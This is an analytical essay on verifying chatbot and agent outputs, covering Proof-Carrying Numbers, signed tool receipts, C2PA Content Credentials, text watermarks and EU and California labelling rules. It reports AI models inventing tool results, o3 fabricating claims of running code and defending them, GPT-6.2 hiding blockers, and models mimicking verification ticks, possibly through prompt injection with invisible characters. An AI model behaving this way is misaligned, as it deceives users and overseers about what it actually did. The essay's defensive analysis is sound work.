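The 6.4 has no claim tag here, so the verifier classes it as bare, adds nothing, and leaves the model's tick in place. Solatorio's proof relies on the software ignoring such symbols, but readers can still see them. The sample code removes old marks only inside claim tags, to avoid adding a badge twice when the software processes the same text again.

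How convincing the imitation looks depends on the renderer. The sample code draws its marks with HTML. A renderer that accepts HTML from the model might display a perfect copy, perhaps with an invented source that appears on hover. One that blocks HTML would still show a plain tick. The World Bank's blog post for general readers, *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, shows the verified mark as a tick in square brackets, which any model can type.

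Like other mimicry, the extra tick could come from a prompt injection or from the model copying badges it has seen in earlier answers.

The renderer therefore has to clean the model's text as well as check the numbers. Deleting every tick would remove legitimate ones, such as those in a packing list, and even deleting only the ticks beside numbers would remove the one in "2 towels ✓". It would be simpler to reserve the badge's design for the software, as a chat product can with its notices, and to show any tick the model types as a plain grey symbol. But no filter of this kind would catch the sentence "All figures below have passed verification."

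The blog post says that PCN "ensures no number appears official unless it matches the authoritative dataset". Without this cleaning, that claim holds only for the badges the software draws, and a reader might mistake other things for those badges.

### PCN at the World Bank

The World Bank, which created PCN, uses it in Data360 Chat, a chatbot for the bank's development statistics. The bank has also released the code for other developers in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, with ready-made packages and a small demonstration app. No organisation outside the bank seems to have announced that it uses the protocol.

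The World Bank's *Data analysis (Data360)* includes instructions for users that list only two states. "Verified" means that the number is grounded in a result the user can trace, and "unverified" means that the model stated it without one. This omits the useful distinction between a number that contradicts its record, which is probably wrong, and an untagged number, which may be correct. The assistant sometimes treats a question as general knowledge and doesn't consult the database, so even a correct figure, such as 5.7%, has no record behind it.

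The World Bank also warns that PCN is "not legal or audit sign-off" and doesn't replace the user's judgment. This is more cautious than the heading above the badges on the chatbot's home page, "See which numbers you can trust". A figure can match the database and still be wrong for the user's purpose, for example because it isn't adjusted for inflation.

The instructions tell users to ask the assistant which tool result a surprising number came from. This could mislead them, because the answer is model-generated text, just like the "proof" that ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks. Users should instead check the details attached to the badge, which come from the stored record. The instructions also describe badges only for numbers in the assistant's message, not for those in charts, which users are perhaps most likely to copy.

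The International Monetary Fund has chosen a design closer to SymGen. *StatGPT* (Boukherouaa, Danforth and Harikrishnan, 2026) reports that chatbots tested for the fund's project often gave plausible but wrong figures. In the fund's system, the model writes a structured query to a source of official statistics, which supplies the figures. If the software displays the result directly, the model cannot change the figures. It can still query the wrong series, just as it can name the wrong field in SymGen or the wrong record in PCN.

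Unlike these designs, PCN lets the model write "nearly 6%" where that reads better than 5.69201612823412, but it also lets the model write a wrong number, such as 6.4. Having the software insert the value is safer for a table of statistics or a drug dose, where nobody needs elegant phrasing.

### What an unmarked number means to a reader

Nobody appears to have tested whether readers understand PCN's marks, and Solatorio leaves this to future work. How readers interpret an unmarked number is especially unclear. PCN treats a missing mark as a sign of uncertainty, but most numbers people read have no mark, and readers don't usually distrust those numbers for it. Warnings on flagged numbers could make this worse, because an unmarked number next to a flagged one may look as if it passed the check, much as some people in the browser study took the absence of a phishing warning as a good sign.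 Studies of labels on news and images raise the same concern.

The closest evidence comes from *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which 81 people rated true and fabricated summaries. Without any signal, they rated the fabrications slightly higher than the true summaries (6.28 against 5.78), a difference that could be due to chance. With a display such as "5/5 Claims Verified", they rated the true summaries 4.15 points higher.

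But the researchers had set the display by hand so that it was always right. They separately tested the software meant to produce it, using 200 AI answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the software's measure of supporting evidence scored 0.47 at telling false answers from sound ones. Its full score, which also considers whether the model gives consistent answers, reached only 0.54. Readers respond to a count of verified claims, and they would have had little way of knowing that the software's count was so unreliable. PCN's check is far more reliable because it compares two numbers instead of judging whether web pages support a claim. The study can't show how people read an answer with both marked and unmarked figures, since each summary had either full support or none.

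Readers may also assume that a badge covers the words around it, as Solatorio warns. In a sentence such as "Growth of 5.7% shows that the reforms worked", the figure would have a badge, although the software has checked nothing about the reforms. Similarly, an automatic checker tested in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) judged simple data claims accurately but never flagged the one claim that the researchers considered unverifiable, which required judgment about context. Participants who were less comfortable with data were also more willing to leave the checking to the AI, so the people most likely to rely on the badges may be those least able to recognize what the badges don't cover.

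Students in *Verified, not generated* (2026) trusted AI study materials because a tutor they knew had checked them, and the study warns that such a label can keep its effect after the checking has become cursory. PCN's checks are automated, so fatigue doesn't weaken them, but someone can loosen the policy they apply. Solatorio proves that loosening the policy can add badges but never remove them. If a company changed from exact matching to a 5% tolerance, its chatbot would therefore look more reliable to users even though the model and data were the same. The hover text should state the rule, for example "Matches the World Bank's record when rounded to one decimal place".

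It should also give the date, because statistical agencies revise their figures. A badge on 5.7% shows that the number matched the record when the software checked it, but the official figure may have changed by the time a user reopens the chat a year later.

The World Bank advises people to prefer verified figures for decisions and slides. But once someone pastes "5.7% ✓" into a slide, the tick is ordinary text that a colleague could have typed. Solatorio proposes an optional extension in which data providers sign their records. A recipient could then check who issued the figure, if whoever copied the number also copied the signed record.

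## Signed receipts for what an AI agent did

When software sends an email or searches a calendar for a model, it can sign a record of the action and its result, just as it can sign a figure. The product can then compare this *receipt* with the model's account of its work. In 2026, several researchers proposed receipts for AI *agents*, models that carry out a task by calling one tool after another.

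### How often models invent tool results

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools and counted the runs in which a model reported a tool's result although no tool had run. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These are minimum figures, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was 65.5% by the judge model's count.

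The test program caused much of this. If a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the program ended the run without carrying out the call and accepted the answer, even though it was written without the tool's result. The nine commercial models ran no tool in 469 of 1,350 runs, and in 462 of those they had written a call and an answer together. Stopping the model as soon as it had written a call would probably have prevented most of these cases. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs here, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

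The models are also old. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini, and none is among the best that companies now sell, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The simulated tools don't seem to have caused the invented results. When four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks with both kinds of tools, they invented results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones.

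Gurram's test with human readers is more relevant to a chat product. Three people marked a sample of answers as right or wrong, and Gurram could check 85 of those answers against the tools' output. In eight of the 85, no tool had run, but most of the readers accepted the invented result. They had seen a description of the task and the model's answer, which is about what a chat user sees. A common automatic check, which looks for words from the task description in the answer, did no better. It gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4% when the correct score was 5.6%, because an invented answer can contain those words too, as when a made-up forecast for Mumbai includes the word "Mumbai".

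### From o3 to GPT-6.2

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had described similar behaviour in April 2025, in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI's o3 could not run code in those tests, but it often told users that it had run code. In one case it said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. When users questioned such claims, o3 added further details to defend them. Transluce suggested that one cause was that the software discarded o3's reasoning after each reply, so o3 no longer had that reasoning when a user asked how it had reached an answer.

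Deception is still a concern with new models. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, covers a New York Times report that OpenAI scrapped the model's release in September 2026 because it fell short of safety standards. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Extra instructions in the coding tool Codex made these omissions much rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

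An omission can be harder to notice than a false statement. Suppose a user asks for a summary of five spreadsheets and the software can't find one of them. The model summarises the other four and writes "Here's your summary". Nothing in the reply is false, so the only sign of the problem is the failed attempt to open the fifth file, which the software can record.

### How Basu's receipts work

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that compares a model's claims with what its tools returned. A zero-knowledge proof instead shows that a computation ran correctly, without revealing everything that went into it. Researchers have built such proofs for language models, but they take minutes or longer to produce, and a model can run correctly and still write something false.

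If a user asks whether Alice has written about a deadline, the process runs like this:

1. The software searches the user's email. It creates a receipt with an identifier, the name of the tool, hashes of the search and its output, the number of results, some extracted facts and the time.
2. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't see.
3. It sends the model the user's question, the search results and the receipt's identifier, along with an instruction to label every factual claim by its source.
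4. The model writes a reply and a separate list of its claims. Each claim has a tag, such as "direct tool output" or "inference", and the identifier of the receipt that supports it.
5. A checking program looks up each receipt, tests its signature and compares the claim with its contents.
6. The user sees the reply with a trust level for each claim or paragraph. The five levels are Fully Verified, Mostly Verified, Partial, Unreliable and Ungrounded.

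The tags come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the ways people come to know things. Besides direct output and inference, the tags cover comparisons, outside sources, claims that something is absent, and claims with no evidence.

The model doesn't always supply the tags. Claude did so in about 92% of replies, GPT-4 in 88% and open models in 85%. NabaOS treats every claim in an untagged reply as ungrounded. This is fail-closed, but a correct answer can get a poor label because the model omitted the tags.

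### Three emails from Alice

Suppose the search finds three emails, and the receipt records a count of 3, the sender "Alice" and the subject "Deadline update".

| The model's claim | Its tag | What the checker does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice sent you 3 emails | Direct tool output | Compares 3 with the recorded count of 3 | Passes |
| Alice sent you 5 emails | Direct tool output | Compares 5 with the recorded count of 3 | Fails |
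| Alice seems worried about the deadline | Inference | Confirms that there are emails from Alice | Passes as an inference |

The tag on the last claim is useful because it shows the user that the model is interpreting the emails. But the check behind the tag is weak because it only confirms that the emails exist, so "Alice seems relaxed about the deadline" would also pass. If the model wrongly tagged Alice's worry as direct tool output, the checker would have to search the recorded facts for something that supports it, and Basu acknowledges that this comparison is less reliable.

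A checker can also miss small additions. The sentence "Alice sent you 3 emails about the deadline" has the right count, but the receipt shows only one subject line, so the other two emails may be about lunch. A checker that compares only the number and the sender would pass the sentence.

Suppose the model adds "I've told her you'll be late", although it never called a tool to send a message. There is no receipt, so NabaOS labels the claim ungrounded. But it gives the same label to anything the model states from general knowledge, and in Basu's tests 71.2% of ungrounded claims were correct. A user who had learned that ungrounded claims are often right might believe this one too. However, the software issues exactly one receipt for every tool call, so if all email goes through it and it has no receipt for a message to Alice, the agent didn't send one. Telling the user "No email has been sent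 to Alice" would be far more useful than labelling the claim "Ungrounded".

### What the test measured

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 made-up exchanges in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. He started with correct replies, inserted six kinds of errors into 1,200 of them and left the other 600 unchanged.

| Inserted error | Share caught |
| --- | --- |
| A reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
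| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact, such as a different sender | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference stated as a fact | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The check added less than 15 milliseconds to a reply, which nobody would notice, and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct ones.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of the rates in the table, which is 87.2%. Basu also reports detecting 94.2% of invented tool calls, but every one cited a receipt that didn't exist, so looking up the identifier should have caught them all. Basu calls this check deterministic and doesn't explain the misses.

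A bigger limit is that Basu inserted the errors himself, in forms his checker was designed to find. In Gurram's runs, the models simply stated the weather rather than citing a false receipt number. NabaOS would probably label such a claim ungrounded, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

Real replies can be much messier, as Gurram found when he tried to check them automatically. One of his rules withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. It withheld 62 answers from GPT-4o-mini, but by a rough automatic measure only 24% of them were wrong, compared with 56% of the model's answers overall. The rule did worse than picking answers at random, partly because it also counted list numbering and parts of dates.

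The benchmark also has far more errors than a good product would. Two-thirds of its replies contain one, so at Basu's overall rates about 98% of the warnings are justified. If only 100 of 10,000 replies contained an error, NabaOS would flag 91 of those and also 396 correct replies, so about four in five warnings would be false alarms. Users would soon learn to ignore them. Only 9 of the 9,513 unflagged replies would contain an error, but 99% of all replies would be correct even without any checking.

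None of the six kinds of error is an omission, so Basu's results don't show whether receipts would help with the problem OpenAI found in GPT-6.2. They should help, because NabaOS keeps a receipt for every call and can find the calls a reply doesn't mention. A product could use this to add "Could not open budget.xlsx" below the summary of the four spreadsheets. It would have to be selective, since an agent may make several failed attempts that don't affect the result, but it clearly should mention a file that the user asked for by name.

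### What the signature leaves out

Basu says that changing the result count would invalidate the signature. The formula he prints doesn't do this:

signature = HMAC(secret key, identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)

HMAC is the shared-key method from the first section. The count, the extracted facts and the duration appear in the receipt but not in the formula.

| Part of the receipt | Alice's search | Does the signature cover it? |
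| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier, tool name, time | "email search" and when it ran | Yes |
| Hash of the search | A long code | Yes |
| Hash of the output | A long code | Yes |
| Number of results | 3 | No |
| Extracted facts | Alice, "Deadline update" | No |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds | No |

Someone who could edit the stored receipt could therefore change the 3 to a 5, and the signature would still be valid. The checker would then accept "Alice sent you 5 emails" and reject the correct count of 3. A model that only writes text can't edit the receipt, but an agent that can run commands on the user's computer might be able to, because NabaOS stores its receipts locally, though such an agent might also be able to find the key.

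The mistake may be in the paper rather than in Basu's software. The easiest fix is to include every field in the signature. Alternatively, the checker could keep the original search results, confirm that they match the signed output hash and recount the emails. That would also catch a mistake in the program that extracted the count.

### Who can check a receipt, and who can forge one

Because HMAC uses a shared key, anyone who can check one of Basu's receipts can also forge one. This works for a user who runs the agent on their own computer and wants to catch the model's mistakes, but not for a user who wants to check on a company.

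Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a customer, "I've submitted your refund claim", and the airline later finds no claim. The customer can't check the receipt without the airline's key, which the airline couldn't reasonably give to every customer. If instead the airline said the chatbot had done something and the customer denied it, the airline could create a receipt months later with any date. A public-key signature would let the customer confirm that the airline issued the receipt, but the airline could still backdate it.

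Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, address the same problem in research, where a scientist who controls an experiment's logs can report results it never produced. They argue that an independent service should hold the signing key and that anyone should be able to check the record with a public key. They also want the record to show how many times the researcher ran the experiment, including failed attempts, because a researcher could present a genuine record of one good run and omit ten bad ones. An agent's receipts could mislead in the same way if a company kept the receipt for a successful booking and discarded the one for a duplicate charge.

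### Genuine receipts for wrong answers

A receipt shows what a tool returned, but the tool can be wrong. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites an incident in which a tool returned a saved error page instead of the content an agent needed. The page arrived in the normal format, and the agent turned it into a confident analysis. NabaOS could have signed that output, and claims that matched it would have passed verification. In Basu's tests, 1.3% of Fully Verified claims were false, and he attributes most of them to errors of this kind.

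Panthi and Abdelfattah's software looks for results that can't be right. It learns from normal runs that, for example, a price should be above zero or an order's total should equal the cost of its items. When a result breaks one of these rules, the software sends the model a message naming the broken rule and other tools to try. The researchers call this message a receipt, but it is an unsigned warning to the model, not a record for the user. In tests with planted faulty results, four models completed 28.1% of tasks with these messages and 10.9% without them. Warnings without the list of other tools had no measurable effect.

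The method works best on the kinds of fault it has learned to detect. Detection fell to 46% on other kinds, and even a perfect set of such rules would miss a believable but wrong price.

The model can also send a tool the wrong request, and the receipt for that request would still be genuine. In another of Gurram's experiments, the test program secretly changed one detail of the first request, such as replacing London with Manchester. When the altered request ran without errors, 71.0% of answers were wrong, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change. The models rarely corrected the request after receiving the wrong city's weather.

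A user who had asked about London might notice the mistake if the product displayed the request as "Forecast for Manchester, 14:02". Basu's receipt stores the request only as a hash, which no user can read. Hashing keeps private details out of the record, but a notice for the user has to show the readable version, including Ana's full address if the request was to email her.

### When the receiving service signs

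In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives the agent's request signs the receipt. Figuera objects that the software signing Basu's receipts is on the same side as the agent, so whoever controls it can sign something false. A mail service that accepts an email, for example, knows directly that it did so and ideally has no reason to help the agent lie about it.

In Figuera's protocol, Sello, a user's agent might, for example, ask a mail service to email a report to Ana and present a digital permit. The permit contains the user's public encryption key, and the issuer has signed the permit so that the agent can't swap in a different key. The mail service sends the email or refuses, and records the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the reply. It encrypts this record so that only the user can read it, signs it and adds it to a public log.

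The log's design makes it hard to alter old entries without detection, and independent witnesses countersign its state. To check the agent's actions, the user's software searches the log for receipts linked to the permit. It confirms each one is in the log, looks up the mail service's public key, checks the signature and decrypts the contents. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, not counting the time to reach the log over the internet.

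The log also records when each receipt arrived. If a thief steals the mail service's signing key, the service can cancel the key as of a certain time, and software will reject any receipt signed with it that reaches the log later. The thief can write an earlier date inside a false receipt but can't change the arrival time in the log. A log like this would also prevent the airline from backdating a receipt.

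Sello would expose an invented action fairly well. If an agent claims to have emailed Ana and the mail service never received a request, no genuine receipt exists. The same would have been true of ChatGPT's promise to report Allan Brooks's conversation. But a receipt can also be missing when the action did happen. Figuera points out that a log could return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and each of the ten would pass every check. An agent could also use a service that doesn't issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and sees no reason for services to start issuing receipts unless regulators require them, payment systems demand them or customers prefer services that offer them.

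The independence that Sello relies on may also be missing in ordinary products. If Gemini sends an email through Gmail, Google runs both the agent and the receiving service. Users could still catch Gemini's mistakes with a receipt signed by Gmail, as they could with any good log, but the signature wouldn't help users who distrust Google. A receipt signed by a separate mail company would be better evidence for them.

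Sello also assumes that the user holds a private key. Most chatbot users have never managed one, and anyone who loses theirs can't read their old receipts. The chat company would probably offer to keep the key and check the receipts for the user. The user would then be relying on the company's word again, although an expert with access to the key could still check the receipts.

### Sealing each claim to a trace

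A product can keep an accurate log and cite a real passage but still attach the citation to the wrong sentence. For example, an agent might answer two customers, and a fault might attach the citation for the first answer to an unrelated sentence in the second.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a receipt that prevents this. The receipt records where a claim appears in the answer, the exact passage that is supposed to support it, which version of the source the agent read, and a hash of everything the agent did up to the answer, in order. A further hash covers all of these together, so if someone moves the receipt to another sentence, another run or a newer version of the source, the hashes no longer match.

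The researchers tested this by swapping parts between receipts 1,280 times, and the checker caught 1,275 of the swaps. A citation and a separate log caught 18% of the cases in which a claim came from somewhere else. Giving the citation and log a shared run number raised that to 23%, while the combined receipt caught 99%. The researchers designed these swaps, as Basu designed his errors, so the results show that the checks work as intended but don't measure how often real products mix up their records.

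A matching receipt doesn't mean that the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues sensibly keep the two questions separate, since they need very different checks. Their simplest test of support accepts a claim if at least half its words appear in the passage, so it treats "Ana has not received the report" as support for "Ana received the report". It accepted all 16 claims that the researchers wrote to exploit this weakness. A better checker, which looks for contradictions and mismatched numbers or names, accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in a test of 384 pairs, compared with 32.3% for word matching. It accepted 9.4% when the errors were of unfamiliar kinds.

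The system also depends on a trustworthy recorder. The receipts use hashes, so a company that controlled the recording software could write a false history and compute matching hashes. Hu and colleagues state this assumption and describe outside confirmation of the agent's observations as a possible addition. Signatures from the receiving services, as in Sello, could provide some of that confirmation.

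One of the checks runs the agent again to see whether it produces the same history. This took about 17 seconds per run, compared with less than 2 milliseconds for the other checks. The agent can safely repeat a document search, but it would send Ana's email a second time, so rerunning an action like that would need a simulated mail service.

### What the user would see

Of the three designs, only Basu's puts anything in the conversation.

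| Design | In the chat | What an independent check requires | Who could still mislead the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basu | A trust level for each claim or paragraph | The secret key, which also allows forgery | Whoever runs the agent or its tools |
| Figuera | Nothing; the user's software fetches receipts from the log | The user's private key, the log and a list of services' public keys | The service that signed, or a log that leaves receipts out |
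| Hu and colleagues | Nothing; the receipts are for auditors | The saved answer, history and sources | Whoever runs the recording software |

Trust levels hide the details a user needs. If one paragraph contains the correct "Alice sent you 3 emails" and the invented "I've told her you'll be late", a label such as "Partial" shows that something is doubtful but not which sentence. A wrong email count would probably annoy the user, but they may miss a meeting because of the false claim that a message was sent. Labelling each claim separately would help, but a long reply could then have 20 labels.

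Basu warns that "Fully Verified" means only that the claims agree with the receipts. The label sounds like a much broader guarantee, and the padlock's history suggests that people will believe it. None of the three papers tested its receipts on users.

The receipts would be more useful behind a plain notice. The software could do all the checking and then show what happened, who confirmed it and what remains unknown:

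> Email to ana@example.com · accepted by Example Mail at 14:02 · delivery not confirmed

A user can read the notice without knowing what a hash is, and someone in a dispute could open it to save the signed receipt. The notice names the mail service so the user knows whom to ask.

The notice would also need wording for the time before the receipt arrives. Under Sello, a service can answer the agent immediately and add the receipt to the log later, so the model might write "I've sent it to Ana" while the software is still waiting for the receipt. During that time, the notice could accurately read "Waiting for Example Mail to confirm". If no receipt ever appeared, it should change to "Example Mail has not confirmed this email" rather than "Not sent", because the email may have gone out and the receipt may have been lost.

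## Content Credentials and AI labels: signed provenance for media and text

Signed receipts for agents are still research proposals, but camera makers, photo editors and AI companies already attach signed records to pictures and video. The records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Products show them to users as *Content Credentials*, often behind a small icon with the letters "CR". Each record gives a file's *provenance*, where it came from and how it has changed.

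### The record inside the file

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded bridge with a camera that supports the standard. Leica released the first such consumer camera, the M11-P, in October 2023. Along with the picture, the camera writes a *manifest* into the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as a set of signed assertions about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. For the bridge, it might contain these parts:

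| Part of the manifest | What it holds for the bridge |
| --- | --- |
| Assertions | The camera model, and the date and time of the picture |
| Binding | A hash of the image data |
| Signature | A value that the camera computes with its private key |
| Certificate | The matching public key, and the name of the product it belongs to |

The binding stops anyone from moving the manifest to a different picture. The manifest sits inside the file, so adding it would otherwise change the file's hash. The standard therefore leaves the manifest's own bytes out of the hash.

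When a newspaper crops the picture, its editing program adds a second manifest, which records the crop, refers to the camera's manifest and contains a hash of the new version. An AI image generator writes the same kind of manifest, but its assertions name the generator and record that a trained model created the picture.

### What a viewer checks

A program that reads Content Credentials, such as a browser add-on or a checking website, works roughly like this:

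1. It finds the newest manifest in the file.
2. It checks the signature, which fails if someone has changed an assertion.
3. It traces the certificate to an authority on C2PA's list of trusted issuers.
4. It computes the hash of the picture and compares it with the one in the manifest.

Step 3 guards against impostors who sign with their own keys. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, products that conform to the standard must sign with a certificate that leads back to C2PA's list, and conforming viewers must check that list. C2PA keeps a second list of services that issue time stamps. A time stamp shows that a signature existed on a certain date, so a viewer can still accept the signature after the certificate expires.

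C2PA made the list part of the specification in January 2024. It ran the list unofficially at first and now manages it through a programme that vets products (C2PA, 2025).

The certificates belong to products, so a "trusted signer" here is a camera or a program. If the program lets its user type a name into an author field, the signature protects that name from later changes but doesn't show that the name is correct. Scammers exploited the same weakness when they filled in a blank in Google's signed security alerts.

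According to C2PA's website, any modification to a file will signal tampering. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds that the specification guarantees less. A conforming viewer can detect changes to the credentials and to certain parts of the file, but the specification doesn't guarantee that it will detect changes to other information stored there, which might include an ordinary caption. A reader who sees a valid credential could wrongly assume that it covers the caption too. The specification also doesn't guarantee that two conforming viewers will agree about the same credential.

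### The bridge on social media

The newspaper publishes the picture with both manifests. A reader saves it and uploads it to a social platform, which shrinks and re-encodes the image and discards the manifests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the things that remove credentials. Even if the platform kept the manifests, the smaller image would no longer match the hash, so a viewer would report an authentic picture as altered unless the platform added a signed record of its own change.

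Now suppose someone generates a fake picture of the same bridge, and the generator signs it as AI-made. After an upload to the same platform, neither picture has credentials, so a user can't use them to tell the pictures apart.

Users can therefore learn almost nothing from a missing credential. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made and the rest are photographs. All 500 AI pictures start with credentials, but only 50 of the photographs do, because few people own a camera that adds them. If the platform removes 90% of the credentials, 450 AI pictures and 495 photographs end up without one. The chance that a picture without a credential is AI-made is then 450 in 945, or about 48%, compared with 50% for all the pictures. The result would be similar for any platform that removes most credentials.

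One remedy is a *watermark*, a faint pattern in the picture that software can still detect after the picture is resized or captured in a screenshot. Software can then use the watermark to find the picture in a database that holds a copy of its manifest. The French company Mistral now uses watermarks together with Content Credentials and offers a page where anyone can check a file (Williams, 2026, *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata*). Its app Vibe adds the marks by default, but developers who build products on Mistral's models have to switch them on.

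### Text comes apart

People usually share pictures whole, but they copy text a sentence at a time, fix typos, or paraphrase it, and each of these changes the hash.

C2PA at first left text to outside storage. Its implementation guidance suggests keeping the manifest in a separate repository for formats that can't hold one. Version 2.3 of the specification, dated 5 January 2026, brought manifests to plain text documents. Version 2.4 defines three ways to put a manifest into text, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the page for a free software library that carries them out:

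- A web page can contain the manifest in its code, or a link to it.
- A structured file, such as a program's source code, can hold it in a comment or a header block.
- Ordinary text can carry it as invisible characters.

The third method uses *variation selectors*, characters that normally set which version of a symbol is displayed, such as a black or a coloured heart. There are 256 of them, the same as the number of values a byte can have, so each byte of the manifest can become one invisible character. A 5,000-byte manifest adds 5,000 of these characters to a notice that may be only 20 words long. The manifest survives copying and pasting as long as the user copies everything and the receiving program keeps characters it can't display. If the user copies only one sentence, the manifest is either left behind or attached to text that no longer matches the hash.

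This method conflicts with one of the better defences against prompt injection, which is to give the model only the visible text. 0DIN's email attack on Gemini relied on text the reader couldn't see, and variation selectors can hide an instruction as easily as a manifest. A product that uses this defence would also delete the credential. It could avoid the problem by having ordinary software read the credential and then remove all invisible characters before the model receives anything.

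### Watermarks in words

AI companies also mark text through word choice. In a common design, a secret key picks out a favoured half of the possible next words at every step, and the model chooses from that half more often. Readers don't notice the difference, but software with the key can detect the mark by counting the favoured words.

In 200 words, ordinary text would have about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. If the model's text has 140, the chance of ordinary text reaching that count is less than one in ten million. A 20-word extract with the same 70% share has 14 favoured words, and ordinary text reaches 14 or more about 6% of the time. "I've sent it to Ana" is much too short to test. Rewording also weakens the mark, because the new words were chosen by someone without the key.

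Anthropic added a watermark to Claude's text in 2026. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology policy for Techdirt, objects that a label meaning "some AI was used on this" applies to a person writing in their second language as well as to a scammer. The watermark is also of little use to users of a chat product, who already know that Claude wrote the replies.

### A signed deadline in other words

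Suppose an election office publishes a signed notice on its website:

> Applications to register must reach this office by 5 pm on 13 October. Postmarks do not count.

A voter asks an assistant about the registration deadline. The assistant finds the signed notice and writes, "You can register until 13 October, so make sure you post the form by then." The date is correct, but a form posted on the 13th will arrive late. The notice's signature is still valid, though it covers only the office's text and not the assistant's reply. If the product displayed a "CR" icon beside the reply, the wrong advice would appear to be verified.

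A better signature can't fix this, because the office never approved the new sentence. The product could instead quote the office in a box that the model can't edit, as Air Canada could have quoted its refund policy to Moffatt. Unlike that policy, the office's notice comes from somebody else's website, so the product's software would check the signature on the whole file before extracting the relevant sentences. It would show them with the notice's source and date.

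The voter would still have to trust the product to excerpt the notice honestly. A publisher could let others check an extract by signing each sentence separately, so that "Postmarks do not count" would verify on its own. But each sentence would then be verified without its context, so a sentence from last year's notice, with last year's date, would verify just as well.

The credential also might not show that the office is an election office, because the trust list covers products, and knowing which program created a notice doesn't help a voter much. In *Where are you from*, Paquin (2025), a member of C2PA's technical working group, mentions a further list that identifies news organisations, the Verified News Publisher list of the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Election offices, tax authorities and health services would need something similar before an assistant could safely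 write "from the election office" above a quotation.

### What the law now labels

Two sets of rules took effect in August 2026, one in the European Union and one in California. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Companies that use AI systems to publish deepfakes, or to publish AI-written text on matters of public interest, have to disclose this clearly. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

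The marking duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Older content doesn't need a mark, but Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible. The Commission published a code of practice on 10 June with practical steps for compliance. Companies don't have to follow it, but in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing that they comply.

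California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, and leaves out text. When it took effect on 2 August, companies with more than a million monthly users had to put hidden provenance data in AI-made content, offer users a visible label as well, and provide a free detection tool (Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). The visible label lasted less than two months. On 30 September the state enacted SB 1000, which took effect at once. It removed the option of a visible label and kept the hidden data, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). It also dropped the million-user threshold and replaced the detection tool with one that checks for the company's own hidden data. (The act calls the visible label a "manifest disclosure", which is confusing, since C2PA's manifest is the hidden part.)

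CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) explains that a 2025 amendment requires large platforms to detect standard provenance data and show it to users instead of removing it. The platform that removed the bridge picture's manifests will soon have to comply. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) adds that new laws prohibit deleting digital watermarks.

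| Duty | Applies from | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU: providers mark AI output for software to read | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December for older ones | Text, images, video, audio |
| EU: publishers disclose AI content | 2 August 2026 | Deepfakes and text on matters of public interest |
| California: providers add hidden data and offer a checking tool | 2 August 2026, revised 30 September | Images, video, audio |
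| California: large platforms show provenance data | 1 January 2027 | Content that has such data |
| California: duties for makers of cameras and recorders | 1 January 2028 | What the device captures |

### The mark faces the wrong way for chat

Lawmakers wrote these rules for people who come across AI content where they might not expect it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1000* (2026), lists deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation. On a social feed, a label on AI-made content shows users which items they need to be careful about.

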